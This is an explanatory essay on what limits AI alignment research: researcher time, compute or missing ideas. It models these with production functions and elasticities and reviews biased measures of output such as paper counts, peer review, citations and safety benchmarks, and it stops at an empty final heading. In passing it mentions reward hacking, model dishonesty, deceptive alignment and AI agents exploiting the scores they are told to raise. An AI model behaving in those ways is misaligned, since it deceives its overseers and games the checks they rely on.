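# Measuring the returns to added researchers and compute in an alignment research agenda

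## The dispute about what limits alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, or, as CNN (2024) put it, "operate within human needs and priorities." Some of the problems concern models already in wide use. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, lists several that researchers have not fully solved: adversarial robustness (keeping a model to its rules when a user tries to trick it into breaking them), dishonesty, and reward hacking (when a model earns a high score in training in a way its designers didn't want). Other problems concern future systems more capable than their supervisors. Developers train models partly by asking people which of two answers is better, and that method weakens once people can no longer tell.

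Alignment researchers mostly work on one part of the problem within a research agenda, a line of research with a shared goal and shared methods. One agenda is interpretability, where researchers try to work out from a model's internals why it gave a particular answer. Developers cannot look this up, because a language model computes with very large arrays of numbers that they did not write by hand. If interpretability researchers succeed, a developer who suspects a model of lying could inspect its internals instead of relying on its answers about itself.

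Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to let people supervise work they could not evaluate unaided, usually by giving them AI help. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, in the hope that a person can follow an objection they would not have found alone. In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith calls it an open question how far such techniques can go. He finds it hard to see them enabling an average crowd worker to evaluate new research in string theory.

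Researchers disagree about what limits alignment research agendas. An agenda's bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed it up most, given the current amounts of the other inputs. An agenda is labor-limited if that input is mainly researcher time, compute-limited if it is mainly computing power (compute), and insight-limited if it lacks an idea that neither more researcher time nor more compute would readily produce.

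### Too few researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, written for the AI company Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers." They say they have far fewer people than promising directions to pursue. They also stress that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is taken from vaguer and riskier work, where human judgment matters most.

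Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by considering speed. He writes that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI systems begin to do most capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, those people may run out of time. Some forum writers trace the labor shortage to a shortage of experienced mentors who train newcomers.

Wen and colleagues propose using compute to relieve a shortage of alignment researchers. They built AI agents that ran experiments on one alignment problem, and they describe the result as a way to turn compute into alignment progress. So someone who agrees that labor is scarce might well spend money on compute instead of hiring. Wen and colleagues also expect the bottleneck to move from having and executing ideas to designing tests of whether an idea worked.

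### Too little compute

Some argue that compute is the limit because researchers cannot deduce in advance which training method will succeed, so they have to run experiments, which take compute. Past some point, adding researchers only lengthens the queue for machines. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this reasoning as an objection to forecasts of explosive AI progress, but concludes that there is a good chance compute would not slow such progress until its late stages. It discusses AI development in general. The case for a compute limit applies to an alignment agenda only to the extent that the agenda needs large experiments, and some need hardly any.

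In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers raised some constraint on the path to autonomous AI research in sixteen interviews. They mentioned compute in eleven interviews and data in five. Some who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve, so the count of eleven overstates how many expected it to limit progress.

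A well-known complaint about compute in alignment research comes from OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen anonymous sources that the team never got anything close to that share, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute." According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage stymied the team's more ambitious ideas. This is good evidence that the team wanted more compute than it got, but testimony cannot establish what the team would have discovered with the missing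 chips.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* is somewhat hard to place in this dispute. It argues that alignment needs more than one clever idea, and calls for ways to "productively scale up compute" into better honesty, monitoring and intent-following. This suggests that compute is the limit, but if those ways are missing, buying more chips today would not help much until someone works them out. *The Sweet Lesson* similarly argues that solutions to AI safety should get better as compute grows. For example, a longer debate should make the judge more confident, and an interpretability tool given more compute should explain more of the model. This is advice about which methods to look for, so a reader could accept it and still think the field is short of people to find them.

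Leike complained in 2024 that his team at OpenAI had too little compute. In 2026, at Anthropic, he also co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which claims that human researchers are the bottleneck. Both claims can be true, because which input limits a group's research depends on how much of the others it already has. His OpenAI team of about 25 people, which was struggling to get compute, may have been in a very different position from his later group. A claim that alignment research is compute-limited therefore needs to specify which agenda, where and when.

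### A missing idea

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that execution is no longer the problem, because AI is rapidly automating it. He thinks the scarce skills are formalization, which means turning a fuzzy worry into a question precise enough to work on, and the judgment to choose which questions matter. For example, he wants a more exact definition of deceptive alignment, which is roughly the worry that a model might behave well only because it is hiding other aims. Researchers could then write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. He says that researchers on three of the five agendas he considered explicitly report that they have not found the right crisp questions. He describes the quantitative evidence on how well AI can do this work as "Thin!"

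Africa and Wen et al. disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both expect machines to take over well-specified work, leaving the ability to say what counts as success as the scarce resource. Two of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* made the same point about AI research generally, saying that producing many ideas is fairly easy but telling the good ones from the bad is hard.

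*The Field of AI Alignment*, a forum essay from December 2024, gives a gloomier version of the diagnosis. Its author had hoped that the field would become paradigmatic, settling on shared questions and methods and then moving much faster, but now says that hope "is basically dead." The essay opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. On this view, researchers choose problems that they can make progress on with the tools they have, and adding researchers puts more people on the same kinds of problems.

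Some forum writers argue that adding people raises the odds that somebody finds the missing idea. In the simplest version of their argument, each researcher has a small, independent chance of a decisive insight. If that chance is 1%, the probability that at least one of *n* researchers has such an insight is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten researchers, 63% for a hundred and 87% for two hundred. Research ideas seem to fit this model. One interviewee in the study of AI researchers described them as having a "long tail," with most ideas mediocre and a few very valuable.

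The critics attack the assumptions behind the sum:

- **Independence.** Newcomers need structure and guidance, so they tend to join agendas that already exist. If two hundred people share ten ideas between them, and each idea has a 1% chance, the odds fall back to 10%.
- **Equal odds.** Perhaps the chance is close to zero for most recruits. Some writers would recruit only people at about the level of a physics postdoc. Others call this elitist and wrong.
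- **Time.** If every promising path takes thirty years of one person's thought, starting more paths improves the odds that one succeeds but hardly brings the date forward.

Some critics go further and argue that growth does damage. They say that newcomers take up the time of the people most likely to have good ideas, and that large communities drift towards conformity. If the critics are right, hiring could slow the search for an insight, not just waste money.

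### Institutions

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), offers a fourth diagnosis. It argues that structural barriers hold back automated alignment research more than any lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. The paper disputes a popular plan for letting AI systems do alignment research. In what it calls the "big" version of the plan, the productivity of alignment research depends on how capable the AI is, and so will rise in step with the danger. Some forecasters have inferred that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months, which the paper calls a critical error. Because the argument is about automated research, it does not directly contradict the view that human researchers are in short supply today, but it does suggest that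 a cheap and plentiful supply of artificial researchers would disappoint.

Funders have made related complaints. *How to turn money into AI safety?* relays reports that donors would gladly spend more but cannot find good ways to do so, and its author suspects that the cause is a lack of training, vetting and research groups more than a lack of talent. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, is a recruitment post for grantmakers, so its claim of a shortage deserves some skepticism.

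### What a funder would do differently

Coefficient Giving expects to move about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main partner, Good Ventures, so decisions about what to buy involve large sums. A hypothetical smaller foundation has $10 million, and a researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads. The foundation could pay forty researchers for a year, buy $10 million of computing time for an existing team, or support four people with unusual ideas for ten years each and ask for very little in return.

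If the agenda is labor-limited, the foundation should fund the forty hires, since much of the extra computing time would sit idle with too few people to use it. If it is compute-limited, the hires would mostly wait for machines, and the foundation should have bought computing time instead. If an idea is missing, the hires and the computing time might both produce many papers without progress on the central problem. Funding the four thinkers would then be the best bet, though it could easily produce nothing for a decade. If institutions are the obstacle, all three grants may underperform, and the money would do more good building an organisation able to use it.

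Africa advises funders facing this choice to stop paying for implementation capacity and invest in researchers with good taste, though he says he has low confidence in his view on hiring large numbers of such people. A year later, a foundation would probably not know whether it had chosen well, because forty researchers will certainly write papers, while four thinkers may have nothing to show in their first year whichever diagnosis is correct.

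### Why the argument does not end

Forum writers who favour growth have pointed to a burst of new research groups as a sign that the field is exploring more. A critic agreed that there were new groups but replied that almost none had brought a new agenda, since nearly all the agendas in question were five or more years old. Slow progress is also open to different interpretations. Someone who thinks labor is the limit can attribute it to the field still being tiny for the size of its task, someone who thinks compute is the limit can attribute it to teams short of compute, such as Superalignment, and someone who thinks the field is missing an idea would expect it.

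Two problems make the dispute harder to settle. First, an agenda tends to gain people, compute and AI assistance at the same time, so when it speeds up it is hard to tell which of them was responsible. Second, there is no agreed score for progress. Carlsmith distinguishes research that aims to raise a number, normal science, where experiments and proofs can show that someone is wrong, and conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking about it. In his view, much alignment work is normal science, but some is conceptual, and people have a weak record of reaching agreement on conceptual questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, also stress that many alignment research tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise. They fear that automated research could produce safety assessments that look compelling but are badly wrong.

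Not everyone belongs to one camp. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as writing that risk is "very elastic to how much people try," meaning that it would fall a good deal if the world made a serious effort. This claim is about total effort and leaves open how to divide it between salaries and chips. According to Africa, Greenblatt has named both smart people to execute research and taste in choosing it as bottlenecks.

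So far, people on each side have mostly explained why the evidence fits their diagnosis, and have said much less about what would make them give it up. Someone who thinks alignment research is limited by labor could say how many researchers could be added, over how many years, without faster progress before they would change their mind. Someone who thinks compute is the limit could name a result that a team with ample compute should reach and a team with little compute should not. Those who think an idea is missing could describe in advance a discovery, made by ordinary researchers using ordinary methods, that they would accept as real progress on the core problem.

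## What "returns" means: marginal output, elasticity and substitution

An estimate of how many researchers could join an agenda without speeding it up is a claim about returns. Suppose an interpretability team of ten people produces twenty findings a year that everyone agrees are good, an average return of two per person. The team then hires an eleventh researcher and produces twenty-one the next year. The marginal return, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input, was one finding. A funder who looked only at the average, now about 1.9, might expect a twelfth hire to add nearly two findings, which is probably too high.

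Researcher-hours and chip-hours have no common unit, so economists compare their effects in percentages. The output elasticity of an input is the percentage change in output when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. In the example, ten percent more people produced five percent more findings, so the elasticity is 0.5. Elasticity also equals the marginal return divided by the average return, here one divided by two. An elasticity of 1 would mean that the newcomer added as much as the average colleague, and an elasticity of 0 would mean that they added no findings.

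An elasticity alone does not tell funders what a dollar buys. Suppose an agenda has an elasticity of 0.5 for researchers and 0.5 for compute, and spends $8 million on salaries and $2 million on chips. One percent more researcher time costs $80,000 and one percent more compute costs $20,000, yet either raises output by half a percent, so a dollar spent on compute buys four times as much. A lab free to move its budget would keep shifting money until the last dollar spent on each input bought the same amount of progress, but a nonprofit whose grants pay only for salaries cannot do this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures a lab's total research effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending, and those weights make most sense for a lab that has already balanced its budget in this way.

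### A production function for research

A production function is a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Economists often use one like this for research:

R = A × E^λ, where E = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the agenda's output in a year, L is researcher time and K is compute. E combines L and K into a single quantity of effort, and the weight on researcher time, *a*, is between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by one percent relative to the price of computing time, a lab that minimizes its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ percent.

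People and compute are complements when σ is below 1, meaning that a large amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other, and substitutes when σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the formula for effort becomes L^a × K^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas form. If λ is also 1, the exponents are the output elasticities. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies this form to AI research, with L as the number of people employed in relevant occupations.

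The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, or "stepping on toes." Two teams may race to the same result or unknowingly run the same experiment. If λ is 1, doubling both people and compute doubles output. If λ is 0.75, doubling both multiplies output by only 1.68.

A is the productivity of effort. It falls when ideas get harder to find, usually because people have already collected the easy results, and it rises when somebody has an idea that makes everyone else's work more productive. Researchers can't observe A directly, so they infer it from the part of output that the inputs don't explain. That part also includes the effects of good management, shared standards and luck, so a funder can't tell from a low A whether an agenda lacks useful ideas or is poorly organised.

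### What each diagnosis predicts

A labor-limited agenda has a high output elasticity for researchers and a low one for compute, and a compute-limited agenda has the reverse. In an insight-limited agenda, quality-adjusted output barely changes when L and K both rise. Since raising both always raises E, this can only happen if λ is close to zero or A falls about as fast as E grows. The quality adjustment is essential because the number of papers would rise anyway.

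The table below shows the three cases for *a* = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, with units chosen so that one unit of each input is a balanced mix.

| Diagnosis | Starting point | Double researchers | Double compute | Double both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-limited | L = 1, K = 10, λ = 1 | +83% | +5% | +100% |
| Compute-limited | L = 10, K = 1, λ = 1 | +5% | +83% | +100% |
| Insight-limited | L = 1, K = 1, λ = 0.1 | +3% | +3% | +7% |

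These sharp contrasts depend on σ being low. If σ is raised to 2 in the compute-limited agenda, which has ten units of researchers to one of compute, doubling compute adds 21% to output and doubling researchers adds 73%, because researchers can more easily substitute for the scarce compute. So a team can be short of compute without being compute-limited in the sense that matters when choosing what to add.

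Most agendas probably start nearer to balance, where the diagnoses are much harder to tell apart. Consider an example in which K stays at 1, *a* = 0.5, λ = 1, and only the number of researchers, L, increases. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the formula simplifies to E = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/K), so doubling L from 1 raises E from 1 to 1/(0.25 + 0.5), or 1.33. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and the same doubling raises E to 1.46.

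| Researchers (compute fixed at 1) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |

If researchers and compute are complements with σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however many researchers join, whereas if they are substitutes, output has no ceiling. At the starting point, though, the elasticity for researchers is 0.5 in both columns, so a one percent increase in staff raises output by about half a percent. Even after doubling the staff, which would be a large expansion for most research groups, the two outputs differ by less than a tenth. A funder would have to measure research progress more precisely than that to tell whether researchers and compute are complements or substitutes.

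Duplicated effort makes the result even harder to interpret. If σ stays at 2 but λ is 0.75, doubling the researchers multiplies output by 1.33, the same as for complements without duplication. A funder who saw that result could not tell whether the new people lacked compute or were repeating one another's work. Doubling both inputs would distinguish the two, since output would double without duplication but rise by a factor of only 1.68 with it. A tenfold rise in researchers alone would also distinguish them, multiplying output by 1.8 if they lacked compute and by 3.0 if they were duplicating work.

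### Ideas getting harder to find

The best-known measurements of A come from fields with much better measures of output than alignment has. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the number of researchers working on it. Its main example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which is steady growth of around 35% a year. It estimates the effective number of researchers behind that growth by dividing the combined research spending of some thirty semiconductor firms and eleven equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Growth did not speed up, so productivity per researcher must have fallen by the same factor, or 6.8% a year.

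The size of the fall in research productivity depends a good deal on which spending is counted. With a narrow definition of semiconductor research it is a factor of 8, and with a broad one 26. For Intel alone, which was tiny in 1971, it is nearly 350. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and it fell in more than 85% of the firms sampled. For the United States as a whole, research effort has grown by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has dropped by a factor of 41.

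Two things limit what this implies for alignment. First, Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements, so a constant number of researchers has to deliver constant exponential growth for research productivity to hold steady. They concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" An alignment agenda may not need exponential growth. It might be complete once it produces one reliable method for detecting whether a model is lying. Second, the cases are mostly mature fields, whereas a young field may still be inventing its basic tools. Research productivity can rise as well as fall, and even the American aggregate rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s.

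Bloom and colleagues mostly set λ, the parameter for duplicated effort, to 1 and check their main results with 0.75. They say there is no consensus on its value, and one economist they cite considered values above 1, where researchers help one another so much that doubling their number more than doubles output. They also expect duplication to be worse when a field tries to double its research within a year than when it grows gradually. This matters for any plan to add many people or AI agents to alignment research during a short critical period, since the same total effort might produce less progress if it arrives all at once.

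AI research offers a closer comparison. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. The central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, with computer vision at about 1.2. Tadepalli's own estimate, for the efficiency of running AI models, is 1.07. At these rates, doubling cumulative research input would make chess programs 1.8 times as efficient and language models 3.7 times as efficient.

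Estimates like these depend heavily on which research inputs they include. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by the growth of laboratory staff. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an output elasticity of compute of about two thirds and annual logarithmic growth rates of roughly 1.1 for efficiency, 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for compute. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone gives a return of about 1.3. Including compute, with a weight of two thirds, lowers the return to just under 1. Measuring an alignment agenda's progress against its headcount similarly risks crediting researchers with gains that came from compute.

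### How far compute can replace researchers

The outcome of the worked example depended heavily on σ, but the value of σ for AI research is close to unknown. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, offered a first empirical estimate, using 27 company-year observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing time became much cheaper relative to salaries over that decade, and Whitfill and Wu measured how much the companies increased compute per employee in response. A lab that can easily replace people with machines should increase it a lot.

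In the estimate that used raw compute, the labs shifted a lot between compute and researchers, and σ was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, because an experiment close to the scale of the largest models takes more compute as models grow. With this one change, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises with them.

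So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether progress needs compute or big experiments. Neither estimate is very solid. The 2.58 estimate falls to 1.49 without the years before 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, which seems generous for 0.89, since it is on the complements side of 1. The headcounts include product and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The same series therefore appears on both sides of the regression for frontier experiments. They acknowledge that this essentially assumes the number of such experiments never changed, and that the estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham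 and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later described the findings as inconclusive.

Other writers borrow σ from elsewhere in the economy. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, taken from a model of AI automation built by the research group Epoch AI. He counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute that experiments need, so his σ measures something somewhat different from Whitfill and Wu's. In the debate over software-driven AI progress, Epoch has also pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for people and machinery in American manufacturing.

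Forethought argues against borrowing such numbers. With *a* = 0.5 and compute fixed, unlimited researchers could multiply progress by at most 2 if σ is 0.5, 4 if it is 0.67, 32 if it is 0.83 and about 1,000 if it is 0.91, so a small error in σ can change the ceiling greatly. Economists have typically estimated σ from data in which the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, and a forecast about millions of AI researchers has to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because people eventually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Forethought guesses that σ for AI research is between 0.83 and 1.

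Forethought also answers the version of the problem based on frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and according to Forethought it did not. The argument is fairly good, though progress might have been even faster with more near-frontier experiments.

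All of these estimates and guesses concern work on making AI more capable. For alignment, the choice between raw compute and frontier experiments probably has to be made agenda by agenda. An interpretability researcher who can learn something general from a small model is close to the case where σ was 2.58, because with more time they can design tests that need less compute. A researcher who wants to know whether the newest and largest model hides its aims has to run that model, and extra staff time can't replace that run.

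### Whether alignment researchers build on one another's work

The best-known claim about duplicated effort in alignment is a forum writer's argument that alignment researchers do not "stack." Researchers stack if quadrupling a team of highly skilled people lets them finish in about a quarter of the time. The writer considered five prominent alignment researchers and found that adding each one had not really sped up the work of those before, because people with their own vision pursue a new direction. Research partners and support staff might make one such person about twice as fast. The writer had also tried several ways of getting people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and none had worked.

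These researchers overlap too little to help each other, which is nearly the opposite of what economists call stepping on toes, where researchers duplicate each other's work. The forty hires a foundation might fund would mostly join an existing agenda, where duplication is the bigger risk. In the writer's account, the scarce input is one particular person's thinking, which is not part of L or K, and a maximum speed-up of two looks much like the ceiling that complements produce.

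Several people replied that parallel work shortens the search even if nobody helps anybody else. The same writer had assumed, as a toy model, that every path takes exactly thirty years. A commenter suggested making thirty years the average instead, with success equally likely in any year. Ten independent paths then produce a first success after three years on average, as if ten people had shared one project perfectly. The truth could easily lie between these models. If each path needs ten years of groundwork followed by a random wait averaging twenty, one path takes thirty years on average, ten take twelve and a hundred take a little over ten. The first nine added paths save eighteen years, and the next ninety save less than two. The production function above cannot represent this, because it has no term for time that extra people cannot shorten.

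How much adding researchers helps also depends on how extreme the best research ideas are, and there is very little data on this. One commenter simulated drawing ideas from a long-tailed distribution and found that the value of the best one rose roughly in proportion to the number drawn. With a bell curve the gain is far smaller. The best of ten draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5.

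Other replies disputed the evidence. One commenter would expect people who are good at research but have little practice at management to fail at coordinating a few independent-minded researchers. Another blamed the field's culture, in which people enjoy reinventing concepts and are praised for it, whereas an academic journal would make them build on earlier work. If that is right, λ depends partly on incentives, and funders could raise it by paying for replication and for work that extends other people's results. Research also stacks in a less visible way, because newcomers can read about the approaches others have tried and choose a direction with much less wandering.

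One reader then recalled cases where concentrating brilliant people on a problem had succeeded. Another answered that people remember the successes and forget projects such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme, which took a lot of effort and achieved little. A more useful suggestion was that historians list important discoveries and check how often they depended on one person's long train of thought and how often on many people working side by side.

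## What counts as output when researchers disagree about quality

A production function treats R, an agenda's yearly output, as already measured. Alignment research has no output measure comparable to a transistor count, so a funder who wants to know what forty new researchers added must choose a proxy for R. The usual proxies are all biased, and most make one diagnosis look better than it should.

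### Paper counts

Paper counts are easy to collect and hard to dispute, and they capture how much work people finished. Their weakness is that conferences tend to accept a fairly constant share of submissions. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 414 of 1,678 submissions in 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021) and 2,334 of 9,122 in 2021 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The acceptance rate was about a quarter both times, so a 5.4-fold rise in submissions produced a 5.6-fold rise in accepted papers.

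If the acceptance rate is constant, the number of accepted papers rises with the number of people submitting, whether or not the work gets better. Measured this way, the output elasticity of researchers is close to 1 almost by construction, which makes the agenda look limited by labor even if it is limited by a missing idea.

### Expert ratings

Counting only good papers requires someone to judge which ones are good. Conferences do this on a large scale. Reviewers score submissions without knowing who wrote them, and a committee accepts or rejects each one. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 NeurIPS programme, tested how consistent this process was by sending about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

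Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. The two committees reached different verdicts on 203 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 23% figure treats 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews; without those papers it is 27%. The figure falls to 16% if borderline calls count as agreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

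Much of this noise would average out in a study of a whole agenda. Cortes and Lawrence analysed about 6,000 review scores from 2014. After removing each reviewer's general harshness or leniency, they found that roughly half of the remaining variation came from opinions that reviewers shared about a paper and half from individual reviewers' own opinions. If a funder used similar reviewers, three per paper, to compare twenty papers from before an expansion with twenty from after it, these variances imply a standard error of about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale for the gap between the two averages. Using a hundred reviewers per paper would only reduce the standard error to 0.36, because the papers themselves vary so much, so the funder would do better to collect more papers.

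A bigger problem is that reviewers agree least about the best work. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special prominence and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 process identified poor papers well but good ones badly. If most of the value of research lies in a few exceptional ideas, ratings are least reliable for the papers that matter most. A panel would probably notice if new hires wrote bad papers, but it could easily overlook the one paper that supplied a missing idea. Using expert ratings therefore also biases the results towards the labor-limited view, though less than using raw counts does.

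Authors are not obviously better judges of their own work. In a survey from the same conference, the median author estimated that their paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual acceptance rate was about 26%. Co-authors also disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time. Agreement wouldn't show that the judgments were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree if both chose papers by the number of references.

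### Citations

Citations record whether other researchers used a paper, or at least mentioned it. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the citations of all 414 accepted papers with the reviewers' scores. The correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the scores were no use for predicting which accepted papers would become influential. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to find. Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations.

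Citations miss adoption in industry and influence on policy, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge. They are also a flawed measure of returns. If each paper in an agenda cites ten earlier papers from the same agenda, the total number of citations within the agenda is ten times the number of papers, however good the papers are. The total therefore has the same bias towards labor as the paper count.

The spread of citations is more informative, but it depends on the size of the audience. A paper that opens a new agenda may have three potential citers, far fewer than a paper in an agenda with three hundred researchers. A funder who relied on citations would tend to underrate the four unusual thinkers, at least for the first few years.

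### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Scores are quick to obtain and don't depend on a reviewer's taste, but they may rise for reasons unrelated to alignment research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, is their word for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

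They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of those tests along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability and, for the 21 models with compute estimates, their ranking on training compute. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at about that level is hardly distinguishable from another capability test.

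| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in scalable oversight | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in a conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions, used in scalable oversight | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| TAP | Resistance to automated attempts to break a model's rules | −42.8% | −22.5% |
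| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

A developer could raise the first three scores by training a bigger model, without any alignment research. An agenda that used them as its output would therefore appear to have high returns to compute, which would seem to support the view that compute is the limit on progress. Scores on the last two tend to fall as models grow. If a team kept its TAP score level while its models became more capable, it would have made progress that a chart of the score would not show, and a critic could wrongly conclude that the team lacked a key idea. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the extreme example that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

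Measured progress also depends on the choice of formula. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, while root-mean-square calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, so more capable models get better Brier scores even if their calibration is no better.

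Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing two methods on one model. This suggests that returns could be measured by holding the model fixed and counting only the improvement that the new method adds. They warn, however, that researchers have often abandoned such norms in later work. More capable models may also cause fewer accidents, so a safety score that correlates highly with capability may still reflect real safety gains, but alignment researchers can't claim credit for those gains from the score alone.

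Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, above five of the 21 models with valid results. Another, AgentHarm, tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with nearly the lowest GPQA result, had the best AgentHarm score of the eighteen models in the main comparison. The score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes and ignores whether it refused, so a model may do well partly because it is unable to complete the task.

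Whether R-Judge tracked general capability depended on the metric. Its rank correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 for accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 for the share of safe records that models correctly recognised as safe. The second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models Wang and colleagues tested. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when they had tested eighteen. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their smaller correlations also warrant some caution, although a figure near 90% is unlikely to be due to chance.

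In interpretability, sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as combinations of a few units, and their scores can improve without clear practical gain. AI agents told to raise a score may also find ways to exploit it.

### Adoption

A method that another team chooses to use has met a standard its inventors didn't set. Developers who put a technique into a model they sell also stand to lose if it fails. Adoption can be a hard standard to meet even when inventors are judging their own tools. In the online discussion of Bowkis and colleagues, one commenter who had built prototypes of an interface to help people check AI-generated research said they hadn't found a version worth using in place of their normal workflow.

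Developers adopt methods partly for commercial reasons. Ren and colleagues report, without endorsing it, an argument that alignment in practice means "business alignment", or fitting models to customers' preferences about tasks such as coding and summarizing. Work on a problem that only future systems will have may get no adopters for years. Adoption also depends on access to compute, because a team has to show that its method works on large models before a developer will trust it. Teams without much compute often can't do that, so counting adoptions is likely to make an agenda look more compute-limited than it is. A funder might also see few adoptions only because companies don't always disclose how they train their models.

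### Survival of the claim

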